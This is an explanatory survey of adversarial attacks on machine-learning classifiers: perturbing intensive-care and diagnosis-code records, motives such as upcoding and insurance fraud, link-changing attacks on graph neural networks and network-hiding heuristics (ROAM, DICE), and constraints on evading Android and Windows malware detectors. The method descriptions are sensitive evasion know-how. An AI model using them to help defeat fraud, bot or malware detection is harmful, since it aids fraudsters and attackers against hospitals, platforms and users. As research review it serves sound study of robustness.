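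Suppose the middle half of sodium readings ran from 136 to 141 mmol/L. The remaining readings would then lie between 128.5 and 148.5, and 0.15 of that range is 3 mmol/L. A healthy person's sodium is roughly between 135 and 145, and few doctors would treat a patient differently because a single reading was 136 instead of 139.

Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. If the middle half of readings ran from 0.7 to 1.5 mg/dL, the highest remaining value would be 2.7 mg/dL and a change of 0.15 could be as much as 0.4 mg/dL. The standard definition of acute kidney injury includes a rise of 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours. On these assumed quartiles, the largest permitted change is negligible for sodium but could add a diagnosis for creatinine. An average change of 0.02 would be negligible for both.

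These estimates also assume that the range excluded the filler value used to pad short stays. The study describes the padding before the rescaling but does not specify whether the filler was excluded. If the filler was zero and was included, sodium's range would run from 0 to 148.5, and a change of 0.15 would be about 22 mmol/L, an emergency in a real patient.

A clinician would also look at the readings in order. The attack can lower sodium in one hour and leave the next hour unchanged, and such a brief dip looks like a laboratory error. Most of the hourly laboratory values do not come from a test, because staff take blood only every few hours and the researchers filled the gaps with an average. Altering one real result would change that average and every value filled in from it. The attack therefore makes its 27 changes in feature space, and it is uncertain whether any set of false readings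 would produce them. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they placed no strict constraints on the attack.

Later work suggests that such records do stand out. In *RADAR*, Wang, Tang and colleagues ran a very similar attack on a MIMIC-III mortality model and reported a detector that caught more than 90% of the altered records. They then tried to make the records more realistic by adding a term based on a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution around the altered record. But they gave that distribution the same width in every direction, so the term depends only on the straight-line distance between the old record and the new one. It doesn't account for which measurements rise and fall together, so it can't distinguish a plausible combination of readings from an impossible one.

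Tampering with a measurement is harder than editing recorded numbers. In *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) designed false signals to fool a model that classifies heartbeats. The signals succeeded in up to 65.4% of attempts in software, but in only 3 to 5 of 40 attempts when the researchers fed them into a real sensor.

### The susceptibility score

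Sun and colleagues combined the attacks on individual patients into a score for each cell of the grid:

S = (largest change to this cell in any patient) × (share of patients in whom the attack altered it).

If the largest change to a cell was 0.4 and the attack altered that cell in 10% of patients, the cell's score is 0.04. A measurement's total score is the sum of its 48 hourly scores.

| Measurement | Score, "alive" to "deceased" (rank of 19) | Score, "deceased" to "alive" (rank of 19) |
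|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 0.64 (1) | 1.48 (2) |
| Carbon dioxide in the blood | 0.61 (2) | 0.43 (9) |
| Creatinine | 0.46 (5) | 1.95 (1) |
| Lactate | 0.08 (16) | 0.72 (3) |
| Temperature | 0.05 (18) | 0.04 (19) |

They proposed two uses for the score. Staff could take more care over the measurements at the top of the list, and a hospital could use the score to decide how often to repeat an expensive blood test.

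Sun and colleagues trained five models on different parts of the data and got similar scores from each, so the ranking is not an accident of one training run. Its meaning is less clear. The first factor in the score comes only from the patient with the largest change, who may be very unusual. The score also treats a large change as a sign that a measurement is more susceptible, but it can be a sign of robustness, because it means a smaller change was not enough. Elsewhere in the paper, Sun and colleagues themselves take large changes as evidence that the model was certain of its predictions.

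The attack also selects its 27 or so changes together, for the greatest combined effect. Accidental errors are not coordinated and tend to cancel out, as random noise does in images. The study did not measure how often an ordinary error in a sodium reading changes a prediction, which a hospital would need to know before spending staff time on the list.

The method looks more useful for finding faults in a model. In one patient, the attack changed the prediction from "alive" to "deceased" partly by lowering creatinine. A fall in creatinine usually means that the kidneys are recovering, although it can also result from muscle loss. A doctor might reasonably ask what the model had learned. *Susceptible Temporal Patterns Discovery* (2021) continued in this direction with an attack that searches for vulnerable patterns over time. It also used MIMIC-III and was intended to help monitor patients.

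### LAVA and records made of codes

Diagnosis codes cannot change by small steps, so attacking them required another method. An and colleagues provided one, called LAVA, in *Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* (2019). It works on a patient's history over many visits, each of which has only a few of the many possible codes.

LAVA chooses what to alter by combining saliency and attention. Saliency measures how much the model's output would change if a given entry changed. Attention refers to the weights that some medical models compute for each visit and each code, which determine how much that item counts in the prediction. Watson and Al Moubayed describe a well-known example, RETAIN, which goes through a patient's visits from the latest to the earliest, first weighting the visits and then the diagnoses within them. Its designers intended the weights to help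 doctors understand a prediction, but they also show an attacker who can see them which visits and diagnoses count most.

An and colleagues designed the method to make as few changes as possible and to be unlikely to be detected. They report that it reduced the average precision (AUPR) of attention-based models from 0.5 to 0.08.

Average precision measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. If only one patient is ill, it is 1 divided by that patient's position in the ranking, so it is 0.5 if the model ranks the patient second and about 0.08 if it ranks the patient twelfth. If several patients are ill, it is calculated by finding the share of ill people among everyone ranked at or above each ill patient, then averaging those shares. A model that ranks patients at random has an average precision of about the share of patients who are ill, so if 8% had the disease, LAVA left the model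 no better than chance.

The fall is large, but it is not a success rate and does not directly measure how many predictions flipped. Watson and Al Moubayed wrongly describe it as a fall in accuracy from 50% to 8%.

LAVA also worked in an independent test. When RETAIN was trained to predict death from MIMIC-III records, the attack lowered its accuracy from 81% to 43%. On a Chinese dataset of 110,300 patients, where the model predicted high blood pressure, accuracy fell from 73% to 44%. If the attack left the model's existing mistakes alone, it flipped a little under half of the correct predictions in the first case and about 40% in the second.

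LAVA and the attack by Sun and colleagues are both white-box attacks, which need access to the model's parameters. Ye, Luo and colleagues (2021) argue in *MedAttacker* that companies offer such models as cloud services and keep the parameters private. Their attack only queries the model. It did better than LAVA on one of three datasets, and other attacks that search over medical codes followed.

### Who would gain

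Neither study of patient records explained why anyone would want to change a prediction. Finlayson and colleagues addressed that question in 2018 and again in a 2019 article for *Science*. They expected algorithms to make more of the decisions about payment.

Besides billing, they saw a motive in insurance approval, and the *Science* article by Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues describes how a contest over approvals could escalate. An insurer might pay for the removal of a mole only if a melanoma classifier confirms the need. A dishonest clinic could submit pictures of other patients' moles. If the insurer then checked that each picture belonged to the right patient, the clinic could alter the genuine picture instead. To show that people already go to great lengths for such payments, the 2018 paper mentions a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after more than 3,000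 unnecessary operations.

A third motive is to get a drug approved. If a regulator let an algorithm measure whether tumours had shrunk in a clinical trial, a company could alter the scans taken after treatment. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study in which the median cancer drug had earned $1.67 billion four years after approval.

Some attackers might mean well. The *Science* article describes a hypothetical doctor whose patient badly needs an opioid painkiller, but an insurer's risk model would reject the prescription. The doctor could add codes or phrases to the record that are known to secure approval.

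The experiments behind this argument all used images. Finlayson and colleagues built three classifiers and attacked them by repeating the one-step fast gradient method 20 times, limiting the total change to each pixel to a small amount (ε = 0.02). They made one set of altered images with full knowledge of the target model and another using a separately trained model of the same design.

| Task | Accuracy on unaltered images | Attack with full knowledge | Attack made on another model |
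|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye disease, retinal photographs | 91.0% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Collapsed lung, chest X-rays | 94.9% | 0% | 15.1% |
| Melanoma, skin photographs | 87.6% | 0% | 37.9% |

These percentages do not carry over to medical codes, because an attacker cannot change a code by a small amount, as they can a pixel. The last column probably also overstates how well an attacker would do against models of patient records. Most medical image classifiers start from the same few public networks, so a substitute is easy to find. Finlayson and colleagues describe record systems, however, as fragmented among hundreds of vendors, with terms that vary from one installation to another. A substitute trained on one hospital's records may therefore be a poor copy of a model trained on another's.

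Specialists often disagree about whether a scan shows disease, so an attacker who alters only doubtful scans is hard to catch. Doctors can similarly disagree about how severe a patient's condition is, so a medical coder can always choose the more severe option in doubtful cases without recording anything plainly false.

Attackers can have access to patient records, as they can to medical images, and their access to records is greater. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that hospitals store a digital fingerprint (a hash) of each image when it is captured, so that investigators can detect later changes. The same method could protect a blood pressure reading from tampering, but not a billing code, because the person with a motive to falsify the code is the one who enters it.

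In 2019, the argument lacked an example of a patient-record model that had been attacked and that someone would profit from fooling. The financial incentive lies in claims and approvals, but Sun and colleagues had attacked a model that predicts death in intensive care, and it is hard to see who would profit from that. LAVA came closer because it alters codes, but An and colleagues did not aim it at a payment system either. The *Science* article states that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in healthcare.

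### What upcoding is evidence of

The closest existing practice to an attack was upcoding. *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding* (Dowd, 2025) explains that how common upcoding is depends on its definition, and that official bodies use more than one. The agency that runs Medicare, America's public insurance for older people, gives the example of billing a follow-up visit as a comprehensive visit by a new patient. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, defines upcoding more broadly, as any case in which a patient's coded complexity is higher than it would have been if payment did not depend on complexity. A bill can meet this broader definition even if it contains no false statements.

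Medicare is designed to pay more for fuller coding. When it pays a fixed sum per patient, it computes a risk score from the patient's diagnoses, with an extra amount for certain pairs. In Dowd's example, the payment for a diabetic patient is higher if the patient also has congestive heart failure. With invented weights of 0.2 for diabetes, 0.3 for heart failure and 0.1 for having both, adding the heart failure code raises the score from 0.2 to 0.6. This is correct coding if the patient has heart failure and fraud otherwise.

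Someone who wants to inflate this score does not need gradients or queries, because the weights are public and the best codes to add can be read from a list. The formula also makes no error when it adds up the false codes it receives. Most upcoding is therefore not an adversarial example in the usual sense, although Finlayson and colleagues compare the two. It becomes one when a provider chooses codes so that an insurer's trained fraud detector will pass the claim.

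The *Science* article describes a billing practice that resembles an adversarial attack. The Endocrine Society's website advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse the claim. It recommended billing for the component diseases instead, such as high blood pressure. Every code in the resulting claim is true, but the doctors have left out another true code because they learned from refused claims how the insurer's system responds to it.

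The total cost of fraud is a poor measure of this motive. Finlayson and colleagues cite estimates of $250 billion and $272 billion, but these cover all medical fraud. *Upcoding in medicare* (2024) separates upcoding from billing for services that never took place, kickbacks and unnecessary admissions, none of which depends on choosing the wrong code. The Florida dermatologist did perform his operations, but they were unnecessary. Such fraud shows that some providers will cheat for money, but upcoding is more specific evidence that they will adjust what they write in a record when payment depends on it.

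## 2018 to 2023: changing the links in a social network

Two groups working in parallel first attacked graph neural networks in 2018, the same year as the first attack on a model of patient records. One group's paper, *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018), gives the example of a model that predicts whether a person will repay a loan. People with good credit tend to know one another, so the model rates people with creditworthy contacts as more likely to repay. A criminal could exploit this by connecting with such people on Facebook or LinkedIn, which takes almost no effort.

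### How a graph neural network uses links

In its simplest form, a GNN replaces each node's score with the average of its own score and its neighbours' scores. Suppose a positive average marks an account as a spammer. An account that scores 0.4 and has neighbours at 0.6 and 0.5 averages 0.5, so the model labels it a spammer. If the account gains two neighbours at −1, its average becomes (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.5 − 1 − 1)/5 = −0.1 and the label flips, although its profile and posts have not changed.

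An account's average is harder to change when the account has many links. If an account scores 0.5 and has twenty neighbours at 0.5, the same two additions lower its average only to 0.37.

Most GNNs repeat the averaging, so an attacker can change an account's label without linking to it. In the second round, an account averages its neighbours' new scores, which depend on the neighbours' own links. Suppose the two neighbours of the first account have no other links, and the attacker connects each of them to two accounts that score −1. After one round, the neighbours score −0.25 and −0.275 instead of 0.5 and 0.45. The second round then brings the target to −0.008, just enough to flip its label. This takes four new links instead of two, but none of them connects to the target.

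The usual model in this research is the graph convolutional network (GCN). It starts from a list of features for each node, and training sets the weights that turn those features into class scores. It also gives each link a weight of 1/√(d_u d_v), where d_u and d_v are the numbers of links at its two ends, including each node's link to itself. If the target has 4 links, its link to a neighbour with 4 has a weight of 1/4, while its link to a neighbour with 100 has a weight of 1/20. A new contact with few other links therefore affects the target more than one with many. The standard GCN averages over neighbours twice, so only nodes within two links of the target can influence its label.

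### Nettack

Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, introduced an attack called Nettack. It aims at one node and tries to lower that node's classification margin,

margin = Z(true class) − highest Z(any other class),

where Z is the probability the model gives to a class. A margin below zero means the model has mislabelled the node.

The attacker can add or remove links and can switch yes-or-no features on or off, such as whether a paper's abstract contains a certain word. Each altered link or feature counts as one change. In the main experiments, the attacker could make as many changes as the target had links, plus two, because nodes with more links are harder to attack. A direct attack changes the target's own links and features. An influencer attack changes only other nodes' links and features, as when a fraudster hijacks a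 few accounts to alter the label of an account he doesn't control.

Finding the best combination of changes is intractable, so Nettack chooses them one at a time. It works on a simplified GCN without the nonlinear step between the two rounds of averaging. The class scores then reduce to

Â²XW,

where Â holds the link weights, X the features and W the trained weights. For each permitted change, Nettack computes the exact effect on this simplified model. It makes the most effective change and starts again. A new link alters few entries of Â², so the update is quick. Zügner and colleagues compared this with the fast gradient sign method and found that the gradient was often a poor guide to the effect of adding or removing a whole link. For some links it even had the wrong sign.

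They also wanted the altered network to look normal. In many real networks, the share of nodes with d links is roughly proportional to d^(−α), a pattern known as a power law. The exponent can be estimated as

α ≈ 1 + n / Σ log[ dᵢ / (d_min − ½) ],

where the sum runs over the n nodes with at least d_min links. Nettack fits one power law to the original network, another to the altered network, and a third to both together. It then computes

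Λ = 2 × [ ℓ(original) + ℓ(altered) − ℓ(both together) ],

where ℓ is the log-likelihood, a measure of how well each power law fits. If a single law fits both networks as well as two separate laws do, Λ is close to zero. Nettack rejects any change that would bring Λ to about 0.004 or more. A conventional significance test would raise an alarm only above 3.84, so this is a strict limit.

Nettack applies a similar rule to features, adding a word to a node only if the word often occurs alongside words the node already has. Without this rule, the attack inserted "david" into abstracts about neural networks and "chemical" into abstracts about probabilistic models.

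Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on two citation networks of scientific papers and one network of political blogs from the 2004 US election. For each network they chose 40 targets that the simplified model had classified correctly, and repeated this for five random splits of the data. In the influencer attacks, the attacker controlled five random neighbours of the target. The table gives the share of targets that a GCN still classified correctly.

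| Network | Nodes | Average links per node | No attack | Direct attack | Influencer attack | Random links to other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML (papers) | 2,810 | 5.7 | 90% | 1% | 67% | 61% |
| Citeseer (papers) | 2,110 | 3.6 | 88% | 2% | 62% | 60% |
| Political blogs | 1,222 | 27.4 | 93% | 6% | 86% | 36% |

These results are for a poisoning attack. In this kind of task, a model trains on the same network that contains the nodes it will classify, so the researchers retrained the GCN after each attack. Direct changes were also highly successful as an evasion attack, where the GCN was not retrained.

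The blogs come closest to a social network, and the influencer attack hardly worked there. A likely reason is that a blog with 27 links depends little on any five of its neighbours. Adding random links did far more damage, but the attack was allowed to add many. A blog with 27 links could gain 29 more, all to blogs of the other political camp, and would then have more links to that camp than to its own.

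The direct attack could still do considerable damage when the attacker knew only 10% of Cora-ML, chosen from the nodes nearest the target. The influencer attack needed about 75%. The altered networks also fooled two other kinds of model, although one of them still classified 47% of the targeted blogs correctly. Nettack remains a standard point of comparison, and *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) tests it alongside other attacks.

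### Learning which links to cut

An attacker using Nettack must know the network and some of its labels. Dai and colleagues designed an attack for someone who can see only the model's output labels. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error.

The program changes links one at a time until it reaches the allowed number of changes. It then receives a reward of 1 if the model gives the wrong label and −1 if the label is still right. Over many attempts, it learns to estimate the final reward each change will lead to. A network of 2,708 nodes has about 7.3 million ordered pairs of nodes, too many to evaluate at every step, so the program picks one end of the link and then the other, with at most 2,708 options each time.

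In the tests on node labels, the attacker could delete only one link, which had to be within two steps of the target. Dai and colleagues also tried every permitted deletion to find the most damage an attacker could do. The table shows the GCN's accuracy.

| Network | No attack | Random deletion | Learned choice | Best possible deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 71.6% | 67.6% | 62.7% | 62.5% |
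| Cora | 81.0% | 78.5% | 71.2% | 70.7% |
| PubMed | 79.9% | 79.0% | 72.8% | 71.8% |
| Finance | 88.7% | 87.4% | 85.4% | 85.2% |

The learned choice is nearly as good as the best possible one, even though the attacker sees only labels. The trained program also worked on other nodes without further queries. On a second set of Cora papers, it reduced accuracy from 80.2% to 75.0%, while random deletions reduced it to 78.4%.

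The drops are much smaller than Nettack's because the attack is allowed far fewer changes. With two deletions, accuracy would have fallen to 60% or lower. Dai and colleagues chose not to allow a second deletion, since many nodes in these networks have only a few links and losing two might change what the node really is.

Another test used artificial graphs, so that a simple program could check that the attack had not changed the right answer. The model had to decide whether a graph consisted of one, two or three separate pieces. On graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, it was right 93% to 98% of the time, depending on how many rounds of averaging it used. The attack lowered this to between 49% and 61% without ever changing the correct count. These are clearly errors, though counting pieces of a graph has little to do with classifying accounts.

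### Hiding from older network measures

Investigators have long analysed social networks without trained models, using fixed formulas to find a group's leaders and standard algorithms to divide a network into communities. *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network* (Waniek, Michalak and colleagues, 2016) studied how someone could avoid detection by these methods. The formulas involve no training, so these attacks are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, but the attacker's problem is much the same.

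Waniek and colleagues considered three measures of a person's importance, or centrality. Degree is the person's number of links, closeness is the inverse of their average distance to everyone else, and betweenness reflects how many of the shortest paths between other people run through them. A leader who wants to hide must lower all three without losing influence over the group. Minimising degree is easy, but they proved that finding the best set of changes to minimise closeness or betweenness is NP-complete, as is recovering lost influence.

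They found that a simple rule of thumb called ROAM ("remove one, add many") still works well. A person drops the link to one well-connected neighbour and introduces that neighbour to several of their other contacts. Losing the link lowers the person's degree and cannot raise the other two measures. The introductions preserve some of the person's influence by creating indirect routes to the lost neighbour, and they make other people look more important by comparison.

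Two rounds of ROAM were enough to disguise Mohamed Atta's leading position in a reconstruction of the network behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. The method also lowered the ranking of the most central person in the network behind the 2004 Madrid bombings and in a fragment of Facebook with 333 users and 5,038 links. Its effect on influence was less consistent, and when each round changed four links, influence held steady or rose in four of the six cases shown.

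DICE, short for "disconnect internally, connect externally", is meant to hide a group from community-detection algorithms. Members drop some links to one another and add links to outsiders. The algorithms look for groups with many links inside and few to the rest of the network, and DICE weakens both signs.

To measure how well a group is hidden, Waniek and colleagues averaged two quantities. One is

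μ′ = (communities containing members − 1) / [(all communities − 1) × largest number of members in any one],

which rises as the algorithm scatters the members. The other, μ″, is the share of outsiders whom the algorithm places in a community with at least one member. Suppose a network has 26 people, six of them in the group, and the algorithm finds four communities. It splits the members 3, 2 and 1 among three of these, which also contain 15 of the 20 outsiders. Then μ′ = 2/(3 × 3) = 0.22, μ″ = 0.75 and the average is 0.49, where 0 means fully exposed and 1 fully hidden. Results varied across the seven algorithms tested, and one called Infomap was the hardest to fool.

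The paper's best-known examples are terrorists, but much of its argument is about ordinary users. Earlier research had shown that an analyst can infer private facts about people on Facebook from their links and from what other users disclose. Governments were making more requests for user data, and Waniek and colleagues thought effective legal protection was unlikely under authoritarian regimes. Activists in those countries may have good reason to hide who leads them. The researchers acknowledged that knowing how to hide also helps criminals, and they advised security agencies to develop tools that consider more than the pattern of links.

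People who hide by changing their links give up real friendships and add new links that may serve only as disguise, and each new link needs another person's consent. Waniek later co-wrote *Hiding in Multilayer Networks* (2019), which extends the study of centrality to people connected in several networks at once. Other researchers have since used gradients for a similar purpose. *The Right to Hide* (2025) reports that a gradient-based method concealed a node's community in 82% of trials on one small network, against 31% for ROAM. The comparison favors the newer method because Waniek and colleagues designed ROAM to hide a person's importance, not their community.

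### Attacks on larger networks

Most of these studies used networks that were tiny by the standards of social media. Dai and colleagues used a much larger finance network, with 2.4 million buyers, sellers and credit cards, but they deleted only one link at a time near a single target. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues point out in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) that researchers often called PubMed large, although it has only 19,717 nodes. Attacking it with existing methods took about 20 gigabytes of memory.

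Gradient-based attacks are hard to scale because they normally consider every possible link, and the number of possible links grows with the square of the number of nodes. For a citation network of 111 million papers, a table of all possible links would take up 49 petabytes. Geisler and colleagues estimated that earlier attacks would need about an exabyte, or a billion gigabytes, to run on this network.

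Their own attack needed 11 gigabytes. At each step it considers only a random sample of the possible links. It keeps the ones that look most damaging and replaces the rest with new candidates. It may never consider most of the possible links, but on small networks it did about as well as attacks that consider all of them.

They also corrected a flaw in attacks on a whole network, as opposed to one target. *Deep Learning on Graphs* (2018) credits Zügner and Günnemann with the first of these. Such attacks usually tried to raise the model's average error, measured by cross-entropy, which keeps growing as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. Much of the budget therefore went on nodes that the model had already mislabelled. Geisler and colleagues instead maximised

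tanh( highest score of any other class − score of the true class ).

The tanh curve is steepest at zero and flat at both ends, so the attack concentrates on nodes whose labels are close to flipping.

They tested the single-target version as an evasion attack, giving the attacker full knowledge of the model and the network. The table shows the share of targets for which the attack succeeded against an ordinary GCN.

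| Network | Nodes | Budget: 25% of the target's links | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 2,800 | 38% | 65% | 96% |
| Citeseer | 3,300 | 42% | 66% | 85% |
| Computer science papers | 169,300 | 92% | 100% | 100% |

The larger network, of 111 million papers, was much easier to attack. An attack with a budget of 25% succeeded about 90% of the time against a GNN designed for very large graphs. The researchers' defence reduced the success rate to 30%.

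In a test on a network of 2.4 million products, changing about 2% of the links lowered the model's overall accuracy to below 60%, no better than a model that ignores links. This is a useful measure of how much the model depends on links, but 2% of that network is more than a million links, and someone who runs fake accounts is unlikely to be able to change that many. The single-target results are more worrying, because a quarter of one account's links may be only a few.

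### When the model is right to change its answer

Researchers had mostly assumed that a few changes to a network left a node's true class intact, because people can't check thousands of nodes by eye as they can a photograph. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues tested that assumption in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) and found that it often fails.

They compared the model with a reference classifier that stands in for the truth. A change is adversarial only if three conditions hold:

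1. The model and the reference agreed before the change.
2. The reference gives the same answer after the change.
3. The model gives a different one.

If the reference changes its answer too, the model has made no mistake.

Gosch and colleagues generated artificial networks with two classes of nodes. They linked nodes of the same class with probability p and nodes of different classes with probability q. The nodes' features also differed somewhat between the classes. Because the researchers knew these rules exactly, they could calculate which class was more likely for any node, before and after an attack, and use this as a reliable reference.

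Suppose links within a class are four times as likely as links between classes, and a node has three links, all to class A. If we ignore the node's features and assume links are so rare that missing links are weak evidence, the odds that it belongs to A are 4³, or 64 to 1. If an attacker adds two links to class B, the odds fall to 4 to 1. The node still probably belongs to A, so a model that switches to B has been fooled. But Nettack's budget would allow five changes to this node, enough to remove all three original links and add two to B. B would then be the more likely class by 16 to 1, and a model that answers B would be right.

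Most nodes in real networks have few links, so this case is common. Gosch and colleagues found that, for most nodes, the usual budgets allowed many changes that altered which class was more likely. Preserving the degree distribution does not prevent such changes. An attacker could repeatedly pick two links and swap their endpoints until none of the original structure was left, while every node kept the same number of links.

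They also found the opposite fault, which they called over-robustness. Every GNN they tested sometimes kept its original answer after the evidence had come to favor the other class. Conventional tests count this as resistance to attack, but a model that gives every node the same label can never be fooled by a change in links, and it is useless. Over-robustness made up a considerable part of the robustness that earlier tests would have credited to these models.

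The objection weakens Nettack's near-total success rates more than it does the results of Dai and colleagues, who allowed one deletion. How far it applies to social media depends on what determines the label. Someone who leaves one circle of friends for another may really have changed political community, but a spam account remains a spam account whoever it befriends. For a spam account, the calculation by Gosch and colleagues shows when the links have become so misleading that even the best possible classifier would be wrong if it relied on them. The operator has still escaped detection, and a better-trained model of the same kind would not have helped.

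### Which links an attacker controls

The budget in these experiments limits how many links the attacker can change, but usually not which ones. On a real platform, other people must accept a friend request, and an attacker cannot delete a link between two strangers. Dai and colleagues made their attack somewhat more realistic by allowing changes only near the target. They noted that befriending someone with no mutual friends, or adding many friends in a short time, might look suspicious to a platform.

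Later attacks were designed around what an operator can do. *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) describes a 2020 method that adds forged accounts to the network instead of changing existing links, which its designers considered more realistic. In *RoBCTRL*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also criticize earlier work on GNNs as unrealistic. They test an attack on bot-detection data in which the operator controls only some accounts, can add only a limited number of links and cannot see inside the detector.

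## 2019 to 2021: from altered feature values to working programs

Malware researchers also had to ask what an attacker could change in practice. Many of their early attacks altered a list of feature values, but nobody had shown that a working program could have those values.

Xu, Kolosnjaji and colleagues (2020), in *MANIS*, faced this problem when they attacked Adagio, an Android malware classifier that counts how often each type of function occurs in an app. In their example, an app has 52, 34 and 98 functions of three types, and one gradient step changes these counts to 53.5, 32.5 and 99.5. Function counts must be whole numbers, and removing functions could break the app, so they restored the second count to 34 and rounded the others up to 54 and 100.

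The corrected counts are possible, but an attacker still has to build an app with them. Xu and colleagues proposed adding functions that the app never calls. In one version of the attack, increasing the number of functions by 22.7% made a simplified version of the Adagio classifier mislabel 72.2% of malicious apps. The original Adagio splits each count into thousands of yes-or-no entries, and the same method fooled it only 6% of the time. The evaluation measured mislabeling but did not include running an altered app.

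In *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*, Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021) say that an altered Windows program must keep the Windows file format, still run, and still do its malicious work. A file can have a well-formed header but fail to start because the header gives the wrong address for the first instruction. Another file may start normally but no longer steal anything. Ling and colleagues also note that security companies treat malicious files as private property and rarely release them. This probably helps explain why so many studies stopped at feature values, since a researcher who has only a list of features has no program to run.

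### Four constraints on a real attack

Pierazzi and colleagues moved the attack from the feature vector to the object itself. They write φ for the feature mapping, so a program z has the feature vector x = φ(z). The attacker applies a transformation T, usually a sequence of smaller changes, which turns z into another program T(z). The aim is then to

minimise F(φ(T(z))) over all valid transformations T,

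where F is again the lead of the "malicious" score over the "harmless" one. A transformation is valid if it meets four constraints.

1. **Available transformations.** The attacker must be able to make the change automatically. The add-only rule in earlier malware attacks is a constraint of this kind.
2. **Preserved semantics.** The altered object must still do what the attacker needs. No general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike, so Pierazzi and colleagues define this through a set of tests. For every test τ, the result for T(z) must match the result for z.
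3. **Plausibility.** A person who inspects T(z) must take it for a genuine object of its kind. When Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019) altered source code to imitate another programmer's style, they asked developers whether the result looked natural.
4. **Robustness to preprocessing.** Routine cleaning must not undo the change. Formally, A(T(z)) = T(z) for every cleaning step A that the defender is likely to use, such as removing unused code.

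Several earlier attacks look weaker by these standards. Grosse and colleagues added permissions to an app's manifest, but a simple tool can find and delete permissions that the app never uses. The bytes that Kolosnjaji and colleagues added to the end of Windows files are also easy to remove. Yang and colleagues (2017) altered the code of real Android apps but broke most of them, with failures starting after about ten modifications.

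An attack can also depend on a feature that the classifier should never have used. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) attacked PDF classifiers and found that the presence of fonts had been critical to the decision. An attacker can easily add fonts to a file, but a defender who knows of the attack can just as easily make the classifier ignore them. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore consider an attack stronger if it does not rely on such features.

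### Side-effect features

An attack can fail because of the other features that change along with the wanted one. Suppose a linear classifier gives an app a score of 0.9, where a positive score means malicious. The attacker wants to add a feature with a weight of −1.2, which on its own would bring the score down to −0.3. But the code that contains this feature also includes a network address, with a weight of −0.1, and needs a permission, with a weight of +0.5. The new score is

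0.9 − 1.2 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.1,

and the classifier still labels the app malicious.

If the app already had that permission, adding the code would not change the permission feature, and the score would fall to −0.4. The same code can therefore disguise one app but not another.

Pierazzi and colleagues call these additional changes side-effect features. They write

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η,

where δ is the change the attacker wanted and η is everything else that changed because the program had to meet the four constraints. In the example, δ has one entry and η has two. Side effects do not follow the gradient, so they can help the attacker or get in the way. They are also hard to calculate in advance, because combining two programs involves steps such as renaming duplicate items, and the outcome depends on both programs.

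If an attacker brings the score only just below the threshold, the side effects may push it back up. Aiming for a much lower score leaves some room for these effects. Under the same rules, a real program may score as low as the best feature vector but can never score lower.

### When an attack exists, and how to look for one

Let Ω be the rules for changing feature values, such as "features may only be added", and let Γ stand for the four constraints on real objects. Pierazzi and colleagues assume that any transformation that satisfies Γ changes the features in a way that satisfies Ω. An attack on a real program can then exist only if

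some δ that satisfies Ω gives F(x + δ) < 0.

The proof is that if a valid T fools the classifier, then the change it makes to the features, φ(T(z)) − x, is such a δ.

Because of this result, defenders who prove that no δ within Ω fools the classifier also know that no real program within those limits will fool it. But the proof doesn't cover changes outside Ω. Grosse and colleagues stopped after 20 added features, and malware authors can add more, so a classifier that withstood every attack with up to 20 additions might still fail against an app with 50.

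Finding a suitable δ is not enough, because no program may correspond to it. An attack is certain to exist if a further condition holds:

for every δ that satisfies Ω, some T that satisfies Γ gives φ(T(z)) = x + δ.

Images meet this condition because an attacker can set each pixel independently, but programs generally do not, because of side effects. However, the condition is much stricter than necessary for an attack, since a single transformation that fools the classifier is enough, even if most feature vectors are out of reach. An attacker who can control some of the features exactly can also restrict the search to those.

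Pierazzi and colleagues distinguish two main ways to search. One of them, gradient-driven search, uses the model to work out which features to change, then looks for a transformation with roughly that effect. The attacker needs to know the model, or have a good substitute for it, and needs a way to get from a feature back to code.

A problem-driven search starts from the object: the attacker changes it at random, checks the model's score and builds on the changes that helped. Xu, Qi and Evans altered their PDF files this way, using a method modelled on evolution. They then ran the altered files in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to confirm that the malicious network activity was still there. This kind of search can work with the model's outputs alone, but it may waste many attempts on changes that a gradient would have ruled out.

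### The test on 170,000 Android apps

Pierazzi and colleagues tried a gradient-driven attack on Android apps from 2017 and 2018. They had 152,632 harmless apps and 17,625 malicious ones, which they labelled using VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus products. They counted an app as harmless if no product flagged it and as malicious if at least four did, and left out apps flagged by one to three. They trained the classifiers on a random 66% of the apps and attacked malicious apps from the rest. The attacker knew the training data, the features and the weights.

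One target was DREBIN, the linear classifier that earlier Android attacks had also used. The other was Sec-SVM, a hardened version that Demontis and colleagues had proposed in 2017. An ordinary linear classifier may put a lot of weight on a few features, so a few additions can disguise an app. Sec-SVM caps the size of every weight. If an app scores 1.1 and the most useful features have weights of −0.6, two additions bring the score below zero. With a cap of 0.25, the attacker needs at least five.

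The cap also made the classifier less accurate. Before any attack, DREBIN detected 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps (90%), while Sec-SVM detected 4,108 (69%). Pierazzi and colleagues attribute this loss partly to the defence and partly to how they trained it.

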